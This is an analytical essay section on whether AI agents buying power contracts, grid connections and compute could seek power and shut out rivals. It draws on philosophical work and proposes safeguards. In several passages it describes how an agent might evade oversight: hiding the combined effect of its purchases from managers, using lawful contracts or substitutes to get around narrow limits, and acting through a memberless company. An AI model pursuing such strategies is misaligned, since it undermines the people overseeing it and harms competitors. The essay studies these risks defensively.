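Carlsmith (2021) argues in detail for the first premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people and their surroundings. If such a system is planning in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, he expects it, by default, to seek money, compute, infrastructure and energy, because these are useful for a very wide range of objectives. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

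Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from other harmful behavior with the example of an AI system that manages an electrical grid. A flaw in the system's objectives makes it supply only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep control. An agent that bought too much electricity because of a bad forecast would likewise only be making a mistake. It would be seeking power in Carlsmith's sense if it reserved a substation to stop other companies from computing and its own company had never wanted that. If the company did want it, the agent would be doing its job, and the company would be at fault.

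Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical version of the idea. Their agent moves between the states of a simple world, and a reward function gives each state a value. They measure the power of a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power = average of [(1 − γ)/γ × (highest achievable total reward − reward in the current state)]

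Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two others and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

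This gives an agent that buys electricity a reason to have several possible sites and suppliers, but only a weak reason to buy up all of them. With *n* equally promising options, the best one is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so a second option adds 0.17 and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. The model also has only one agent, so it cannot show that the agent would gain by leaving competitors with less.

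The theorem describes perfect decision-makers, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to imperfect decision-makers, including systems that learn from experience, as long as changing their settings can redirect them toward different outcomes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems of this kind.

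*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence. Many arguments move from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. The second claim needs separate support. More money would help most people achieve their goals, yet many turn down a better-paid job because of the hours.

Even an agent that wanted power might not know which electricity contract would give it more. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but points out that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, 300 MW in Texas next year might be worth more to one agent than 1,000 MW in Virginia in 2032, and less to another. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of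 near-absolute power, and no buyer of electricity is close to that.

An agent might also sign long contracts without wanting control over compute. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance. A 20-year fixed-price contract is such a choice, so holding many of them would be poor evidence that an agent was trying to shut others out.

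### From wanting compute to denying it

The first premise concerns an agent's reason to acquire compute, while the third concerns keeping it from others. An OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes shows how the first can lead to the third. OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders had little direct use for the ramps, but they learned to lock them away because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defenses.

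Electricity could play the same role as the ramps if an agent's objective depended on beating a competitor. An agent told to raise one AI company's market share might benefit if a rival lacked power. An agent told to run the company's computers as cheaply as possible would not, and holding idle power would raise its costs.

In a later essay, Carlsmith acknowledges that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. To predict whether an agent will seek power in ways people don't want, one has to compare its best way of doing so with its best alternative. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how satisfied she is with her job. In rough terms, an agent with a probability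 *p* of success would seek power if:

*p* × (value of the power − dislike of the steps required) − (1 − *p*) × dislike of failure > value of the alternative

Suppose an agent values control of a region's power at 10 and its ordinary work at 3, and has a 50% chance of gaining control. If it had to break into a utility's computers, its dislike of the steps might be 6 and its dislike of failure 8. The left side would be −2, which is less than 3, so the agent would stay with its ordinary work. If it could use lawful contracts instead, its dislike of the steps might be 0 and its dislike of failure only 1, because it could resell the power at a small loss. The left side would be 4.5, so the agent would buy the contracts. A rule against lawbreaking could therefore lead an agent to use contracts without reducing its interest in control.

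But contracts are slow. If a five-year wait cut the value of control to 5, the left side would fall to 2, and the agent would again choose its ordinary work. Carlsmith similarly argues that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no use for extra computers that it could get only later. Many useful tasks are short, though he thinks companies will also want agents for longer ones, such as helping a business grow over five years. Buying electricity is among the longest of these.

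### Moral rules that permit a chokepoint

The second premise concerns the rules an agent follows. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI system can follow a respectable set of moral rules and still be dangerous. He focuses on deontology, the family of moral theories that judge actions mainly by duties and permissions rather than consequences. Deontology seems a natural choice for safe AI because it usually includes strong duties not to harm people.

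One of D'Alessandro's examples resembles the argument about electricity. Some philosophers believe it is wrong to create new people because every life includes suffering. D'Alessandro imagines an AI system that accepts this view but may not use force. It might find a permissible way to acquire a large share of the resources civilization depends on, then refuse to sell them at affordable prices so that having children becomes unattractive. He presents this only as a possibility. Whether the rules would permit it depends on how the system understands harm and coercion.

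D'Alessandro raises the same concern about libertarian theories, which put individual rights and voluntary exchange first. Many libertarians agree that property rights must give way when a monopolist takes all of a scarce vital resource, but he doubts that they have a clear principle for preventing such catastrophes while keeping a strong right to self-ownership.

A rule against lawbreaking forbids more than theft and violence, because antitrust law also limits deals meant to shut out rivals. But most large purchases of power and grid connections remain lawful, so the second premise holds for the rules it names. A fuller set of moral rules might forbid some of these purchases.

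### Nozick's waterhole and the new drug

Nozick's theory in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) is a good test of this because it gives unusually strong protection to property and voluntary exchange. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to others no matter how good the goal. But he also limits ownership itself, through a condition he takes from John Locke and calls the Lockean proviso. A person cannot gain full ownership of something nobody owned if this leaves others, who can no longer use it, worse off than before, unless the person compensates them.

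Under this rule, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. An owner also may not take one waterhole and buy all the others, even if every seller agrees. The limit applies even if the other waterholes dried up by chance. Nozick calls the limit a "historical shadow" on each owner's title because it follows property through later sales. It restricts what owners do together as well as alone.

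A medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. Others are no worse off than if he had never made it, and they can still get the same chemicals. Someone else may even buy his entire supply.

Under Nozick's theory, the second premise fails in the extreme case, because a series of voluntary purchases can add up to a violation. An agent that followed the theory would have to check each contract for force and fraud, and also keep track of its total holdings and their effect on others.

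### Which power contracts resemble the waterhole

A contract for an existing reactor resembles buying a waterhole that others already drink from, especially where the public helped keep the plant open, as electricity customers in Illinois did at Clinton. But nobody loses the use of the plant if it keeps supplying the grid, as it does under most of the large contracts. The proviso would become relevant if a buyer took the output off the grid and others could not replace it.

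New plants and uprates look more like the drug in Nozick's example, because they take nothing that other customers were using. The comparison is weaker for new gas plants, because Nozick assumes that the researcher's chemicals are easy to obtain, and gas turbines are not. A company that reserves turbines its rivals need may leave them worse off, even though its own plant adds to the power supply.

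Reactor restarts fall between these cases. Nozick writes in a note that the situation would be different if the last waterhole had survived because its owner took special precautions. Microsoft could make this argument about the Crane reactor, as could Meta about Clinton if the plant would otherwise have closed.

But Nozick also considers someone who finds a natural medicine in a remote place. At first he deprives nobody, since no one else would have found it. As time passes, someone else probably would have found it, so his right to exclude others may need a limit. For the same reason, Nozick suggests limiting patents to roughly the time someone else would have taken to make the invention. By analogy, if another buyer would have paid to restart Crane three years later, Microsoft's moral claim to exclude others would weaken after three years, although its contract lasts twenty.

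A reserved grid connection is the closest match to the waterhole because the holder usually didn't create the spare capacity on the lines, others cannot quickly replace it, and leaving it unused helps nobody. Existing owners can also benefit from events they didn't cause, as Constellation did at Eddystone.

*On water drinkers and magical springs* (2015) questions whether people who create something automatically satisfy the proviso. The answer depends largely on the comparison used. If a developer had never existed, its power plant would not exist either, so excluding others from the plant leaves them no worse off. But they are worse off than they would be if the developer had built the plant and they could use some of its output. Nozick's treatment of the drug relies on the first comparison, which favors the owner.

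Nozick's proviso would also do little for a rival AI company. It compares people's situation with a world without private property, a baseline so low that Nozick expects violations only in a catastrophe. A startup that cannot get a substation is still far better off than that. An agent that followed his theory could not leave homes and hospitals without electricity, but it could probably keep competitors from training AI models. If the danger is that one party has far more compute than anyone else, the proviso would not prevent it.

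Nozick thought the proviso would almost never matter, because each purchase of a scarce good raises the price of what remains. He allowed for an exception in which someone secretly bids to all the owners at once, and each sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. Confidential power contracts provide some of this secrecy, and software can negotiate with many sellers at the same time. But public auction prices and waiting lists for grid connections make the effect of large purchases harder to hide.

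### How much authority an agent would need

An agent's ability to control compute through these contracts depends on its legal and financial position. An agent that only advises a company can recommend sites, forecast prices and draft contracts, but people decide whether to sign. It could still influence their decisions by presenting each purchase as a sensible hedge and leaving out the purchases' combined effect. Managers who rely on one agent for both the forecast and the recommendation would find this hard to notice.

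Under US law, an agent with delegated authority can already make binding contracts within the limits the company sets. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act protects such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the party it binds. The company, not the agent, holds the rights and owes the money. If the agent exceeded its instructions, the company might still have to honor the deal if the seller had good reason to think the agent had authority.

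The third possibility is that an agent acts through its own legal entity. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, so an agent cannot own property or sign a contract for itself. Some legal scholars have suggested that a limited liability company could commit to following software's decisions and then continue without human members. But under the model law that many states base their rules on, a company generally dissolves after 90 days without members. Banks must also identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it.

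Money would be a larger obstacle for such an entity than its legal status. Sellers may want a large deposit or a guarantee from a young AI company, and TensorWave, which had human managers and a real business, did not complete its lease at Fermi's Texas site. An agent with no credit history would be less likely to complete a deal unless a rich person or company backed it.

Directors, lenders, utility engineers and sometimes state regulators also have to approve parts of large deals. Sellers of wholesale power report their contracts to FERC every quarter, and listed companies must disclose contracts that are material to their business. Retail and purely financial contracts can be less visible, and people who approve one step may never see the whole pattern.

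The delay between signing and delivery gives people more time to respond. AI companies usually replace their models long before a new plant or an uprate delivers electricity. The contract would stay with the company, so an agent that wanted the electricity for itself would need its successor to share its goals. Carlsmith notes that even copies of one model might each want power only for themselves. Reserving a connection, by contrast, can block a rival long before the holder uses any electricity.

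### What agents have done in business

The argument depends on agents being better at ordinary commerce than they have been. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them.

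Newer models did better in a second phase of the trial, but they still needed help with the law. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were willing until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. A rule against lawbreaking is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of the law, and electricity law is much more complicated than the ban on onion futures.

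A shop in an office is weak evidence about a company's power purchases, and models have improved since then. Researchers also measure how long a task agents can complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. The longest reliable measurements are in hours, and most of the tasks involve software. A power deal can take months to negotiate and then years of studies and construction. If a deal had 50 separate stages and an agent handled each correctly 98% of the time, the agent would complete all 50 without an error only 36% of the time.

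An agent inside a company is far more capable than one on its own because people would correct many of those errors. The company's lawyers would fix the contract, its treasurer would arrange the guarantee, and its engineers would answer the utility's questions. These employees would also have many chances to ask why the company needed so much power.

### Power compared with chips and rented computers

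An agent that wanted compute could get it more directly by renting it. The table compares four things it might hold, each for 1,000 MW, using the prices and assumptions from earlier examples.

| What the agent holds | Approximate cost | What it gets | How others could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power contract | $701 million a year | Electricity, but no computers | Buy from other plants through the grid |
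| Site that can connect soon | $54 million a year to finance | A place to build | Move elsewhere or generate power on site |
| Chips | $20 billion to buy | Computers, once they have a site and power | Order other chips or wait for new production |
| Rented cloud capacity | $11.6 billion a year | Computing that is ready to use | Rent from another provider |

Renting lets an agent start small. At the rate in the table, 1 MW of computing costs about $32,000 a day, and the provider supplies the electricity, chips and cooling. An agent could rent useful compute on a modest budget through its company's existing cloud account, but the same budget would not buy a meaningful share of a reactor.

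Rented compute is also easier for people to take back than contracted power. A provider can close an account in minutes, but leaving a 20-year power contract early can be very expensive. An agent that cared about keeping its resources might therefore prefer the contract, though it would still need computers to use the power.

Chips are probably a better chokepoint than electricity at the national level, because only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced ones, while thousands of power plants can supply the grid. But buying enough chips to leave others short would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. A manufacturer would also notice if one customer tried to buy most of its production.

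Sites and grid connections are the cheapest way to exclude others but the least useful to an agent that only wants to compute. This leaves a gap between the first premise and the third. An agent that seeks compute for its own work would rent computers or buy chips. It would collect unused grid connections mainly if it wanted a particular competitor to have less compute, and it could succeed only if that competitor could neither move elsewhere nor install its own generators in time.

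### Safeguards for agents that buy power

Carlsmith expects that shaping what an AI system wants and limiting what it can do will work better together than either would alone, much as societies prevent crime both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors. A company that wants an agent to run a business cannot train it to avoid every kind of power, because ordinary business includes acquiring money and resources. The safeguards therefore have to distinguish purchases people intended from those they did not.

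Spending limits are the simplest restriction, but the company has to choose carefully what to count. In the earlier example of a 100 MW contract, the buyer's net cost is about $63 million a year, or almost $1.3 billion over 20 years. An annual spending limit would count only a twentieth of that commitment. It would also miss much of the effect of reserving a site, which can delay a rival for years at a low annual cost. A limit should therefore count spending over the full term of each contract and the megawatts the company has reserved in each region.

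Human approval is already normal for deals of this size, but managers usually judge one contract at a time. If an agent recommended ten contracts of 100 MW, each could look reasonable even if together they took half of a region's available connections. The approval form should show what the company already holds in that region, how much of it is idle, and when the company will use the idle part. Someone other than the agent should calculate those figures.

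Requiring the company's approval protects it from its own agent, but does not protect competitors, because a manager might be pleased that the agent's purchases had left a rival without power. In that case the agent is following its instructions, and only outsiders such as utilities, regulators and courts have a reason to object.

Those outsiders need to know who holds which sites and contracts. PJM's registry of data centers above 50 MW will help, but it will not identify every reserved site or financial contract. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their owners to the government. Without that information, a utility will find it harder to tell whether five applicants for connections belong to one buyer. Utilities could require applicants to name their ultimate owners and any agent with authority to sign for them, which would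 help utilities spot such a buyer, whether human or AI.

A limit on cumulative control would address the danger most directly. An agent might be told never to hold more than 25% of the power that new customers can connect in a region over the next three years. If the region could connect 2,000 MW, the agent could reserve up to 500 MW. If it reserved the full 500 MW and a delayed transmission project then cut the total to 1,500 MW, its share would rise to 33% even though it had bought nothing more. The rule would have to specify whether the agent must then release some of its capacity.

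The agent also could not be sure of its share, because many contracts are confidential. D'Alessandro describes this kind of uncertainty as a general problem with absolute prohibitions. A rule that bans every action with any chance of causing serious harm bans almost everything. If the rule instead permits actions above some probability of safety, the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule doesn't help an agent choose the less harmful of two prohibited actions. An agent that might exceed its limit by 1% or by 50% should treat those outcomes differently, but a simple ban does not distinguish between them.

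An agent with many options may also find a way around a narrow limit. If the limit covered only grid connections, the agent could reserve turbines or land instead. A broader limit would be harder to get around but would block more ordinary business.

The most reliable protection may be a rule that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a deadline for using a grid connection or giving it up. The deadline would apply equally to a person, a company or an AI system, and would also work when an agent has ordinary goals but its company has ordered too much.
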